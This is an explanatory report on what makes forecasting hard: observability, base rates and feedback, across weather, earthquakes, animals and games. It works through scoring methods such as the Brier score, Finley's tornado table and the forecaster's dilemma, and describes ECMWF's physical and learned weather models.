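# Why some things are far harder to forecast than others: observability, base rates and feedback, from weather and earthquakes to AI

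## What makes a forecast good, and four domains that differ

How well forecasting works depends heavily on the subject. A five-day weather forecast is accurate about 90% of the time, a seven-day forecast 80%, and a forecast for ten days or more about half, according to NOAA's *How Reliable Are Weather Forecasts?*, a page for schools from the US weather and ocean agency. There is no accepted method for predicting the day, place and size of a particular earthquake. No scientist had ever predicted a major earthquake, and none expected to learn how in the foreseeable future, according to the October 2004 version of *Can you predict earthquakes?*, a page by the United States Geological Survey (USGS). The same answer appears almost word for word in USGS's *PubTalk 1/2018 — ShakeAlert*. Weather forecasts improved over much of that period, and by 2017 five-day forecasts were as good as three-day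 forecasts had been in 2005, as Borenstein (2017) reported for the Associated Press.

Three conditions account for much of the difference in how hard things are to forecast: how well people can measure the present state that drives the outcome (observability), how often the event occurs (base rate), and how soon and clearly forecasters learn whether they were right (feedback).

### Basic terms

A *forecast* is a statement about a future event or quantity that can be checked later, such as "tomorrow's high will be 80 degrees". The statistician Rob Hyndman, who edited the *International Journal of Forecasting* from 2005 to 2018, prefers a stricter definition, in which a forecast estimates the whole probability distribution of something that people will observe later. SAS's *Hyndman's 5 Conditions for Easy Forecasting* (2021) reports this definition from a podcast interview. A *probability forecast*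 meets that standard for a yes-or-no event by giving the event's probability, such as "a 70% chance of rain tomorrow". For a quantity, the equivalent is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. Hyndman gives his business clients such a range even when they do not want one, as he explains in Monash University's *Forecasts are always wrong (but we need them anyway)*.

*Lead time* is the time between making a forecast and the event it concerns. A forecast made on Monday for rain on Friday has a lead time of four days.

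The *base rate* is how often a kind of event occurs, per day, year or case, ignoring anything known about the present case. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research illustrates its methods with an invented year in which rain fell on 105 of 365 days, so the base rate of rain was 29% of days. The *reference class* is the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes the base rate. In this example it is every day of the year. A forecaster who counted only January days would have a different reference class and probably a different base rate.

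*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who announced a 29% chance every morning of the invented year would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The forecasters in the example did better, because rain followed 68% of their "rain" forecasts and only 9% of their "no rain" forecasts. Meteorologists use the word *skill* for improvement over a simple benchmark such as the base rate.

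*Feedback* is what a forecaster learns from outcomes, and it is most useful when it is fast, clear and plentiful. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow knows the outcome by tomorrow night and can forecast again the next day.

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated three ways a forecast can be good: consistency (it matches what the forecaster really believes), quality (it matches what happened) and value (it helps somebody decide). In practice, a forecast can have one without another. The working group's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. At an airport, missing a fog may be so harmful that forecasters do well to warn of it too often and accept many false alarms.

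Quality also needs a stated criterion, and published figures for weather often lack one. Three-day forecasts are about 98% accurate worldwide, according to Science News Explores' *Weather and weather prediction*, which takes the number from a 2016 review. Yet Borenstein reported that forecasters were only approaching the point of getting *tomorrow's* high temperature right nearly 80% of the time. Nobody should conclude that tomorrow is harder than the day after next. The two figures must rest on different ideas of "right", and neither means much until the reader knows which. A margin of error is easier to interpret: a one-day temperature forecast typically falls within about 2 to 2.5 degrees Fahrenheit of the actual value, by the National Weather Service data cited in WRAL's *How accurate are weather forecasts?*

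### Weather, earthquakes, animals and games

Weather forecasters predict temperature, rain and wind for particular places, from hours to about ten days ahead. Satellites, radar, ground stations and balloons let them observe much of what drives the outcome, although coverage is much thinner over oceans, deserts and poorer countries, according to Science News Explores. Every station records outcomes daily, so forecasters can check each forecast within days at most. Falko Judt, an atmospheric scientist quoted in Discover's *How Weather Forecasts Are Made*, says weather is one of the few fields where people can accurately forecast how a system will evolve, unlike economics and sports.

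Seismologists work under nearly opposite conditions. They record shaking at the surface in great detail, but earthquakes start kilometres underground, where nobody can directly observe many of the things that decide when a fault slips, such as friction, fluids and pressure. About 17 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more occur worldwide in an average year, according to the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Earthquake Prediction*. On a single fault, major earthquakes may recur only once in several hundred or several thousand years, according to The New Indian Express' *Seismic challenge for AI*, while instrument records go back about 150 years. Seismologists who forecast a fault's next major earthquake may therefore not live long enough to find out whether they were right.

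Forecasts of animal behaviour range from one bird's next movement to the week when a whole population will migrate. An observer can watch the animal and its surroundings closely, but has only indirect evidence of its hunger, fear or memories. A feeding bird makes a new choice every few seconds, and the observer sees it at once, but a migration produces only one outcome per season.

In games, the rules fix in advance what can happen, and a result usually comes within minutes or hours and is indisputable. Games differ in how much players can see. Chess players see the whole position but not each other's plans, while poker players can't see each other's cards. Dice and roulette have no opponent. With dice, as SAS points out, a forecaster needs no record of past throws because the probabilities follow from how the die is made.

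### Hyndman's list

Hyndman's answer to the general question of what makes something easy to forecast has five parts:

1. Forecasters understand the factors that make it vary.
2. They have a lot of data.
3. Their forecasts cannot affect the outcome.
4. The future resembles the past.
5. There is little natural or unexplainable variation.

*Why are some things easier to forecast than others?*, an earlier post on Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, listed only the first three conditions. Electricity demand meets all three. Temperature drives most of it, holidays and the economy explain some of the rest, and suppliers have long records. Exchange rates meet only the condition on data. Their causes are poorly understood, and a widely believed forecast that a currency will rise leads people to buy it now, so the price moves at once and tomorrow's direction is again about as uncertain as a coin toss. A later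 textbook chapter, *Why does forecasting fail?*, adds lead time to the five conditions. Its example is a hospital emergency department, which can forecast admissions well for the next two days but hourly admissions further ahead much less well.

Observability, event frequency and feedback overlap with the items on this list but do not match them one to one. Understanding the causes helps a forecaster only to the extent that someone can measure them. Geophysicists know why earthquakes happen but cannot predict when one will, because they cannot measure the state of the fault. Observability is therefore the practical part of Hyndman's first condition. It also affects his fifth, because variation that looks random to one observer may have a visible cause for another with better instruments. The amount of data depends largely on how often the event occurs and how long people have kept records.

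The list has no separate item for feedback to the forecaster. Hyndman's third condition, in SAS's wording, is that there is "no feedback", but this means that the forecast does not alter the outcome. In this report, feedback is information that returns to the forecaster, as defined above, and more of it is better. A forecast that alters its own outcome is a *performative forecast*. For example, a forecast that intensive-care beds will run out might lead a government to impose a lockdown, which keeps the beds from running out.

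The other conditions all depend on the fourth, that the future resembles the past. Base rates, models and lessons from feedback come from past cases, so they become less useful when the process changes, as hospitals found when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted their admission patterns. A short record can also make a process look more regular than it is. At Parkfield, a tiny settlement on California's San Andreas Fault, significant earthquakes had come every 22 years on average, and those of 1922, 1934 and 1966 left nearly identical seismograph traces. *Parkfield, San Andreas, and the quest for a 'crystal ball'* (Tkalčić, 2026) recounts how scientists used this pattern to forecast, with 90 to 95% confidence, another earthquake between 1985 and 1993. They filled the area with instruments, but the earthquake didn't come until 2004. Few faults had been watched more closely, so the forecast probably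 failed because scientists had inferred a regular cycle from only a handful of intervals.

### The question matters as much as the domain

Weather is generally easier to forecast than earthquakes, but some weather forecasts are much harder than others. Tomorrow's temperature in a city is among the easiest things for a meteorologist to forecast. Whether hail will fall on one street that afternoon is very hard to forecast, because a hailstorm is small and short-lived. The verification group gives a hypothetical case in which a detailed computer model predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region, and storms form there but not in the spots the model indicated. A forecast for the region based on that prediction would be right, but one for a single street could be wrong.

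Earthquake questions vary just as widely in difficulty. Earthquakes of magnitude 5 are so common that a seismologist can forecast next year's worldwide count from the long-run average and expect to come reasonably close, barring a very large earthquake with many aftershocks. Magnitude 8 earthquakes occur roughly once a year, but no known measurement allows anyone to favour one week over another for the next. Because seismologists can estimate the average rate but not the timing, a long window is easier to forecast than a short one. USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* reserves "prediction" for a statement of date and time, location and magnitude, which nobody can yet make. It uses "probability" for the long-term chance, which seismologists mostly derive from the average rate of past events. For the Los Angeles area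 it gives a 60% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 6.7 or more within 30 years. At a constant rate, that is about 3% for any one year and about 1 in 12,000 for any one day. The 30-year chance is high enough to plan a building code around, but the daily chance is too low to justify an evacuation.

Asking a broader question can therefore make an accurate forecast possible. Penn State's *Assessing Forecast Accuracy* explains that a meteorologist cannot give the exact high temperature two weeks from now, but a less specific statement about the same period can still be accurate and useful. A broader question can also make a forecast uninformative. According to USGS, one trick of self-declared earthquake predictors is to claim that a magnitude 4 earthquake will strike somewhere in the United States within 30 days. That prediction will come true whether or not the predictor has any skill.

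A question can have a long lead time and still be easy to forecast. Astronomers can forecast a solar eclipse a thousand years away, while nobody knows whether Google's share price will rise or fall tomorrow, a contrast from Hyndman's lecture in ANU's *Forecasting the future and the future of forecasting*. Lead time makes forecasting harder where small errors grow or new causes can intervene, and both effects are slight for the motions of the Sun and Moon.

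### The intrinsic limit and the accuracy reached so far

When forecasters do badly, either they have not yet found the best method or no method could do much better. The *intrinsic limit* is the best accuracy that any method could reach on a stated question with stated information. It is 50% for a fair coin called before the toss, and 1 in 38 for a number in American roulette if the player knows nothing about the ball. *Why does forecasting fail?* points out that somebody who measured the ball's momentum and spin should be able to do better. The limit depends on the information as well as the question, so a new instrument can raise it.

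Current accuracy is much easier to establish than the limit on accuracy, and people often mistake it for that limit. The three-day weather forecasts of 2005 could still be improved, as forecasters had shown by 2017. How much further forecasts can improve is disputed. The traditional limit for forecasting day-by-day weather is about two weeks, but *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) contests that limit with experiments run in hindsight.

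It is even less clear whether earthquakes can be predicted. PNSN notes that some seismologists think reliable prediction will never come because the process is chaotic. Others are still looking for a way to do it. The New Indian Express describes an AI model from the University of Texas at Austin that reportedly forecast nearly 70% of earthquakes up to a week ahead in a seven-month trial in China. We can conclude little from that figure alone, because a system that raised an alarm every week would catch 100%, and researchers have yet to show the same success in other regions or over longer periods. Decades of failure are good evidence against the methods tried so far with the measurements available, but weaker evidence that prediction is impossible. Either way, people today can disregard a warning that an earthquake will strike on a particular date.

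A reader who meets a forecast in an unfamiliar field should first pin down the question: which event, where, above what threshold, by when. The checks then run in this order:

1. Score the forecaster's past forecasts against the base rate. Daily rain forecasts are the model case.
2. Find out what anyone can observe of the state that drives the outcome, as the atmosphere and earthquake faults show from opposite ends.
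3. Count the past events and examine the reference class, above all where the event is as rare as a great earthquake.
4. Ask how soon and how clearly outcomes come back to the forecaster.
5. Establish whether the forecast concerns an individual or a group, a choice that changes the difficulty of most questions about animals.
6. Look for opponents who can respond to the forecast, as in games, and for any other way in which the forecast could change its own outcome.

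## Scoring a forecast against the base rate

We can measure how hard something is to forecast by scoring past forecasts and comparing the result with what a simple rule would have scored on the same cases. If skilled people with good data hardly beat the simple rule, the event is hard to forecast with current methods. A high score alone doesn't show that the event is easy to forecast, because the simple rule may have scored just as well.

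### Fixing the question and the benchmark

To score the claim "heavy rain is likely soon", we first have to turn it into a question such as "Will the airport gauge record at least 20 mm of rain on 14 May?" In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) reviewed competing claims about predicting film revenues, epidemics and the stock market, and found that the claims were often too vague and inconsistent to evaluate or compare.

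The next step is to choose a benchmark. The usual candidates are the long-run frequency or average (meteorologists call this *climatology*), "same as today" (*persistence*), and a continuation of the recent trend. We can test all three on a set of ten daily temperature forecasts from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research. From the third day to the tenth, the forecasts missed by 2.5 °C on average. The average miss would have been 4.0 °C for repeating the previous day's temperature, 4.6 °C for always forecasting an assumed long-run average of 14 °C, and about 5.8 °C for extending the latest day-to-day change.

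The forecasts therefore cut the average error by 38% compared with persistence, but by 57% compared with the trend. The comparison with persistence is the fairer test, since anyone could have used that rule without effort. Quoting only the comparison with the trend would make the forecaster look better. Eight days are too few to show which simple rule generally works best in that place, so the choice should be based on earlier records.

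### The Brier score and the skill score

For yes-or-no events the most common measure is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it while working at the US Weather Bureau. In its simplest form it is

BS = average of (f − x)²

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast of rain costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

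Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice those on the 0-to-1 scale used for all Brier scores below. Some forecasting tournaments still use the original scale. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), for example, a 50% forecast scores 0.5. Two published scores can be compared directly only if they use the same scale.

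Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%. If she says so, her expected Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better. If she says 0%, it is 0.30. Under a score that simply averaged the size of the errors, she would expect 0.42 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%, so she would do better by exaggerating. A score is *proper* if nobody can expect to do better by stating something other than their real belief.

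The skill score compares the forecaster with the benchmark:

skill = 1 − BS/BS_ref

BS_ref is the benchmark's Brier score on the same cases. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts as good as the benchmark have a skill of 0, and worse ones have a negative skill. In Brier's own example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecasts scored 0.095. Always forecasting a 30% chance of rain would have scored 0.21, so the skill was 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 0.55.

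### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, group together all the forecasts that gave the same probability.

- *Reliability* is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event followed, averaged over all forecasts. It measures calibration, and despite the name a smaller value is better.
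- *Resolution* is the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way. It is large when the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones.
- *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), where p is the base rate. The forecaster has no influence on it.

A forecaster who always states the base rate has a reliability and a resolution of 0, and so scores exactly p(1 − p). Skill relative to that score is (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty, so forecasters beat the base rate only if they gain more from telling cases apart than they lose through poor calibration.

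The uncertainty term is also why we cannot compare raw Brier scores from domains with different base rates. The term is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time, 0.205 for rain on 29% of days, and 0.0099 for an event that happens 1% of the time. For a large earthquake in the Los Angeles area, which has a chance of about 1 in 12,000 on any one day, it is about 0.00008. Someone who knew nothing about the state of the faults could forecast that chance every day and eventually have a far better Brier score than the best rain forecasters.

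The same problem arises in medicine. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025), a biased model for osteoporosis has a better median Brier score (0.064) than a perfect model for smoking (0.168).

Matching the base rates only partly solves the problem. The same work compares two artificial data sets in which the event happens half the time on average. Forecasts with errors scored 0.179 (lower is better) where the true chances were spread evenly from 0 to 1, while perfect forecasts scored 0.200 where the chances clustered around one half. The second set had fewer near-certain cases, so the highest possible skill was lower. A modest skill score may therefore be close to the best achievable.

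### Finley's tornado forecasts

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experimental programme of tornado forecasts. According to Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, Finley used weather maps to judge conditions in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States twice a day from March to May. He called each district "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. A "favorable" forecast counted as right only if a funnel cloud appeared clearly within the district during that period. The combined results were:

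| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the same counts. Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert thought Finley had wrongly assumed that "tornado" and "no tornado" were equally difficult to forecast.

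If "tornado" counts as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%, each of Finley's 95 wrong forecasts adds 1 to the total squared error and the correct ones add nothing. His Brier score is the average, 95/2,803 = 0.03389. Forecasting the base rate of 51/2,803, or 1.82%, every time would have scored 0.01786. Finley's skill is therefore 1 − 0.03389/0.01786 = −0.90, which means his average squared error was nearly twice that of a person who knew only how often tornadoes occur.

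Later in 1884, the logician Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a different measure, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Finley forecast a tornado on 28 of the 51 occasions when one occurred, a hit rate of 54.9%, and on 72 of the 2,752 occasions when none did, a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. His score is therefore 0.52. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and anyone who always gives the same forecast scores 0.

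Both numbers are correct. The −0.90 comes almost entirely from poor calibration. Murphy's split gives Finley a reliability penalty of 0.0186, against a resolution of 0.0025. Nearly all the penalty comes from reading "tornado" as a certainty when tornadoes followed 28% of those forecasts. That reading is harsh, because Finley had only called the conditions favourable. If we replace "tornado" with 28% and "no tornado" with 0.9%, the reliability penalty disappears and the skill rises to +0.14. This score is somewhat too high because the correction uses hindsight, but it shows that his forecasts contained real information. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle also arrived at 0.142 in 1885, using the squared correlation between forecast and outcome, which for yes-or-no forecasts equals resolution divided by uncertainty.

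The Brier skill score is therefore the one to use when deciding whether to take a forecaster's stated probabilities at face value. Peirce's measure shows whether warnings distinguish dangerous occasions from safe ones, whatever probability we attach to them.

A warning with a 28% chance of coming true can still be worth acting on. Suppose precautions cost 1 unit per occasion and prevent a loss of 55 units if a tornado comes. Over Finley's 2,803 occasions, never taking precautions would cost 2,805 units and always taking them would cost 2,803. Following his forecasts would cost 1,365: 100 for precautions and 23 × 55 for the tornadoes he missed. Perfect forecasts would cost 51. Finley's forecasts therefore achieve 52% of the saving that perfect forecasts would, which matches his score on Peirce's measure. The two figures agree because the ratio of cost to loss is about the same as the base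 rate. Ignoring the warnings would be cheaper for anyone whose precautions cost more than 28% of the loss.

Peirce's measure also has a weakness when events are rare, because false alarms hardly affect it. If Finley had issued 72 more false alarms, his score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50, even though the share of his tornado warnings that came true would have dropped from 28% to 16%. Wladimir Köppen, a German climatologist who re-examined the tornado data in 1893, thought one number could not express a forecast's worth. He preferred to publish the whole table, which is still good advice.

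Finley's results look even stranger next to the Joint Working Group's invented year of rain forecasts. The forecasters in that year had 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct "no rain" forecasts:

| | Rain (invented year) | Finley's tornadoes |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 28.8% | 1.8% |
| Forecasts that were right | 83.3% | 96.6% |
| Right if always "no" | 71.2% | 98.2% |
| Brier score | 0.167 | 0.034 |
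| Brier score of the base rate | 0.205 | 0.018 |
| Brier skill score | 0.18 | −0.90 |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Finley wins on accuracy and on the raw Brier score. The rain forecasters win on both measures that allow for the base rate.

### Rare events and the logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the *logarithmic score*. It equals −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, and lower is again better. Both scores are proper, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers both good candidates for yes-or-no earthquake forecasts. They differ most in how they score very small probabilities.

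Suppose an event happens in 100 of 10,000 cases, and one forecaster gives it a 1% chance every time while another gives it 0.01%. The second forecast implies only one event in the 10,000 cases, but the two Brier scores are 0.0099 and 0.0100, a difference of about 1%. The logarithmic scores are 0.056 and 0.092, so the second forecaster's is 65% worse. The Brier score depends on the difference between 1% and 0.01%, which is tiny, while the logarithmic score depends on their ratio, which is 100. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns of the same weakness in medical imaging, where the probabilities given to rare findings barely affect the Brier score, so a naive system may score better.

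The logarithmic score can be too severe, however. It gives an infinite penalty to a certainty that turns out wrong, and if we read Finley's forecasts as certainties, he receives 95 of these penalties. Even a forecast of one in a million receives a penalty of 13.8 if the event happens, about the same as twenty 50% forecasts combined. A single event, or a single mistake in the records, can therefore decide the ranking. Finley admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of his 72 apparent false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported. The Brier score limits the effect of such errors because the penalty for a single forecast cannot exceed 1. For rare events, it makes sense to report both scores against the same benchmark, over enough events to support a comparison.

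### Judging only the disasters

People often evaluate forecasts only after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, and a court later convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, many people credited the economists who had predicted it with superior foresight. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use these cases to introduce the general problem that if we examine forecasts only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy.

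Finley's table shows this. He was right on 55% of the 51 occasions with a tornado. Someone who forecast a tornado for every district every time would have been right on all 51, and the score would not have included their 2,752 false alarms.

The problem also affects forecasts of quantities. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part with twice the variance. The ideal forecaster knew the predictable part and gave it as the forecast. An "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5, which was 2.5 times the outcomes' standard deviation. Across all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecaster.

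This happens because extreme outcomes are partly luck. When the outcome was 2, the predictable part averaged only 0.67, so the ideal forecaster seemed far too cautious even though no one with the same information could have done better. The reversal disappears when the predictable part is large enough, so it is most likely to mislead us where forecasting is hardest.

The dilemma gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday, and everyone then asks whether the forecast was any good. A forecaster whose managers review only such days would benefit from predicting enormous demand every morning.

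One way to avoid this problem is to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, we can take every occasion when a forecaster gave at least a 30% chance of disaster and count how often disaster followed. Another way is to use a score that emphasises extremes but still counts every case. Lerch and colleagues tested one that combines Brier scores for questions of the form "Will the outcome exceed this level?", using only high levels. On that score the ideal forecaster got 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. Giving disasters extra weight in an ordinary score does not work, because forecasters can again improve their scores by exaggerating. In Lerch and colleagues' first tests of how well scores distinguish a correct forecast from a slightly wrong one, the specially weighted scores showed no clear advantage over ordinary ones, so an ordinary score over all the cases is often enough.

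### Common errors

The most common mistake is to quote accuracy without a benchmark, as Finley did and many people still do. Martin and colleagues describe a model that supposedly predicted "viral tweets with high accuracy". The model only had to predict whether a post would pass a certain number of retweets, and a naive rule also did extremely well at that. Similarly, NOAA gives a figure of 90% for five-day weather forecasts but doesn't say how often a forecast of normal weather for the date would have been right.

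People can also choose the benchmark after seeing the results. Finley's skill is −0.90 against the base rate but +0.36 against someone who issued the same number of tornado warnings at random. An honest report could include either figure, but the two give very different impressions of his skill. Mathematics alone can't settle the choice. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, proved that no proper score of the usual kind, averaged over separate forecasts, can give every unskilled forecaster the same expected result. Zero skill therefore depends on which unskilled forecaster we use as the benchmark. They suggest that a forecasting system should have to beat the best unskilled forecaster. For the Brier score, that is someone who always states the base rate, so −0.90 is the figure to use if we take Finley's forecasts as probabilities.

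The base rate can be calculated from the test period or from historical records, and the choice affects the skill score. It rained in three of Brier's ten cases, but the forecaster could not have known that beforehand. If the historical rate had been 20%, stating it every time would have scored 0.22, compared with 0.21 for stating 30%, and the skill of the actual forecasts would have been 0.57 instead of 0.55. The historical rate is the better benchmark because a forecaster deserves credit for recognising that an unusually wet period is coming. Murphy notes that a rate calculated from the test period denies forecasters this credit.

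A third error is to judge forecasting by an unrepresentative set of questions. Forecasting a film's box-office takings a few days ahead is much easier than picking the next blockbuster months in advance, and Martin and colleagues complain that advocates of forecasting methods routinely cite success at the first kind of task as evidence that their methods work for the second. It is just as misleading to list unforeseen crises and conclude that forecasting is useless.

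Pooling cases with different base rates can make a forecaster look skilled when they aren't. Suppose that half the forecasts are for a town where it rains on 10% of days, and half are for a town where it rains on 90% of days. A forecaster who always states each town's base rate scores 0.09. Always forecasting the combined base rate of 50% scores 0.25, so the forecaster appears to have a skill of 0.64 despite knowing nothing about any particular day. Measuring skill against each town's own base rate fixes this.

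Forecasting tournaments solve this another way, by comparing people on the same questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe scores that measure how far each forecaster is from the average on a question, and statistical models borrowed from educational testing that estimate both a question's difficulty and the forecaster's ability. These methods are good for finding the best forecasters in a group. They cannot replace the base rate as a test of whether an event is predictable, because a forecaster may be well above average on a question where the entire group did worse than the base rate.

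## Finding out what can be observed: the atmosphere and earthquake faults

A forecaster's record shows how well current methods work, but not why they work or how much they could improve. Both depend largely on how well forecasters can measure the present state of what they are forecasting, and they can measure the atmosphere far better than earthquake faults.

### How meteorologists make a forecast

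Weather forecasting starts with collecting measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives about 800 million observations a day and uses 60 million of them in its physical model, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most of the observations come from satellites. Others come from balloons, which measure temperature, humidity and wind as they rise, and from aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations.

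Even 60 million observations leave gaps. A model needs a value for temperature, wind and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid at the same moment, but the observations come from scattered places and times. In addition, many satellites measure radiation, from which meteorologists have to infer the temperature.

Meteorologists fill the gaps by *data assimilation*, blending a short earlier forecast with the new measurements. Suppose a forecast made six hours ago gives 10 °C for a town now, with a typical error of 1 °C. A thermometer there reads 12 °C, which typically differs from the temperature of the surrounding area by 2 °C. The best blend weights each value by one over its squared error, so the forecast gets 80% of the weight and the thermometer 20%. The result is 10.4 °C, with a typical error of about 0.9 °C, smaller than that of either source alone. ECMWF's physical system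 does this for millions of values at once by searching for the starting state whose short forecast best fits all the observations over several hours. Meteorologists call this state an *analysis*.

The earlier forecast also carries information from well-observed places to poorly observed ones. If stations in North America measured a storm yesterday and it has since moved over the Atlantic, today's analysis will include it even if few instruments are there.

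The third step is to run a model forward from the analysis. A physical model uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move across a grid. ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) has grid points about 9 km apart and uses approximate formulas for anything smaller, such as individual clouds. A learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past analyses to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its present state. Feeding each prediction back into the model many times produces a forecast for days ahead.

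Finally, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting states, often with small random changes to the model as well. This set of runs is called an *ensemble*. If 36 of 51 runs produce rain in a town tomorrow, the raw forecast is a 71% chance of rain. The atmosphere is easier to predict on some days than on others, and the spread of the runs shows how uncertain each forecast is. Meteorologists check the spread against the forecast errors that follow, which it should match on average.

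Forecasters have to keep adjusting the spread among forecast runs to match the size of the errors. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the spread matched the errors very well for the large-scale pressure pattern last winter but was too small for temperature about 1.5 km up. A major upgrade in November 2024 also widened the spread near the ground so much that some runs produced rather extreme weather, and ECMWF expected to narrow it again.

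### How far ahead the forecasts are useful

ECMWF usually measures forecast skill over a large area with the *anomaly correlation*. An anomaly is the difference from normal for the place and time of year. The score is 1 if the forecast anomalies match the observed pattern perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated to it. Below 0.6, forecasters consider the forecast positions of large weather systems too inaccurate to be useful. According to ECMWF's user guide, a single run typically falls to 0.6 after eight or nine days, and the ensemble average after about ten.

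The average of the runs is more accurate than a single run because it smooths out details on which the runs disagree. In data from July 2023 to June 2024, the average's nine-day forecast of the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up was as accurate as the seven-day forecast from one of the varied runs. But averaging also blurs the forecast. If every run has a sharp storm in a different place, the average may not show one.

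Weather forecasts have gained about one day of lead time per decade at the same level of skill, according to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), so a one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a three-day forecast in 1980. ECMWF reports that 2024 was the first year in which its ensemble forecasts of temperature 1.5 km above Europe stayed above a fixed skill threshold more than ten days ahead.

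Forecasts of the weather people feel have improved more slowly. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, found that errors in five-day forecasts of temperature 1.5 km up had fallen by 40% since 1985, while errors for temperature 2 m above the ground had fallen by about 25% in 30 years. But Haiden and colleagues also found that the share of ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors fell from about 7% to 3% in 20 years.

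Forecast accuracy also depends on location. In 2025 the typical error of a five-day temperature forecast was 2.7 °C in the US Midwest and 4.7 °C in Siberia. Siberian temperatures vary only about 20% more, so variability doesn't explain most of the difference. Weather models are known to handle very cold, still air near the ground poorly.

Haiden and colleagues also show that a year with easier weather to forecast can be mistaken for an improvement in the forecasting system. The average error in three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone position fell to a record low, slightly under 150 km. But forecasts from an older model that ECMWF has kept unchanged had also improved, so part of the record was due to more predictable storms that season.

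Better observations account for much of the long-term improvement in weather forecasts. Mass (2026), a meteorologist, considers three-dimensional measurements covering the whole planet the most important cause, ahead of faster computers and better physics. The contributions are hard to separate exactly, because better assimilation methods allowed meteorologists to get more from the same satellites. For example, ECMWF began to assimilate thermometer readings by day and night in its 2024 upgrade. Together with other changes, this improved its winter temperature forecasts for the northern hemisphere by 11% at one day ahead but only 2% at ten.

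ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes forecasting weeks three and four as very challenging, even for broader questions such as whether a whole week will be warmer than normal.

### Learned models in 2025 and 2026

ECMWF put its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into regular use in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15% smaller than those of the physical model. For the large-scale pressure pattern, Haiden and colleagues estimate that learned models are ahead by about a third of a day. That gain equals about three years of progress at one day per decade.

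The learned model predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than the physical model does, but it predicts their strength less well because it makes them too weak. It also does worse on temperature in mountainous terrain. Its grid points are 31 km apart, so ECMWF still relies on the physical model for fine detail and for how the atmosphere and oceans interact.

Learned models have not removed the need to observe the atmosphere. AIFS starts from an analysis produced by the physical system, and it was trained on data from earlier versions of that system. According to ECMWF's notes on the upgrade, the first ensemble version of AIFS produced worse forecasts when tested with analyses from a new version of the physical system. Engineers had to adjust the learned model and introduce it on the same day as the new physical system, 12 May 2026.

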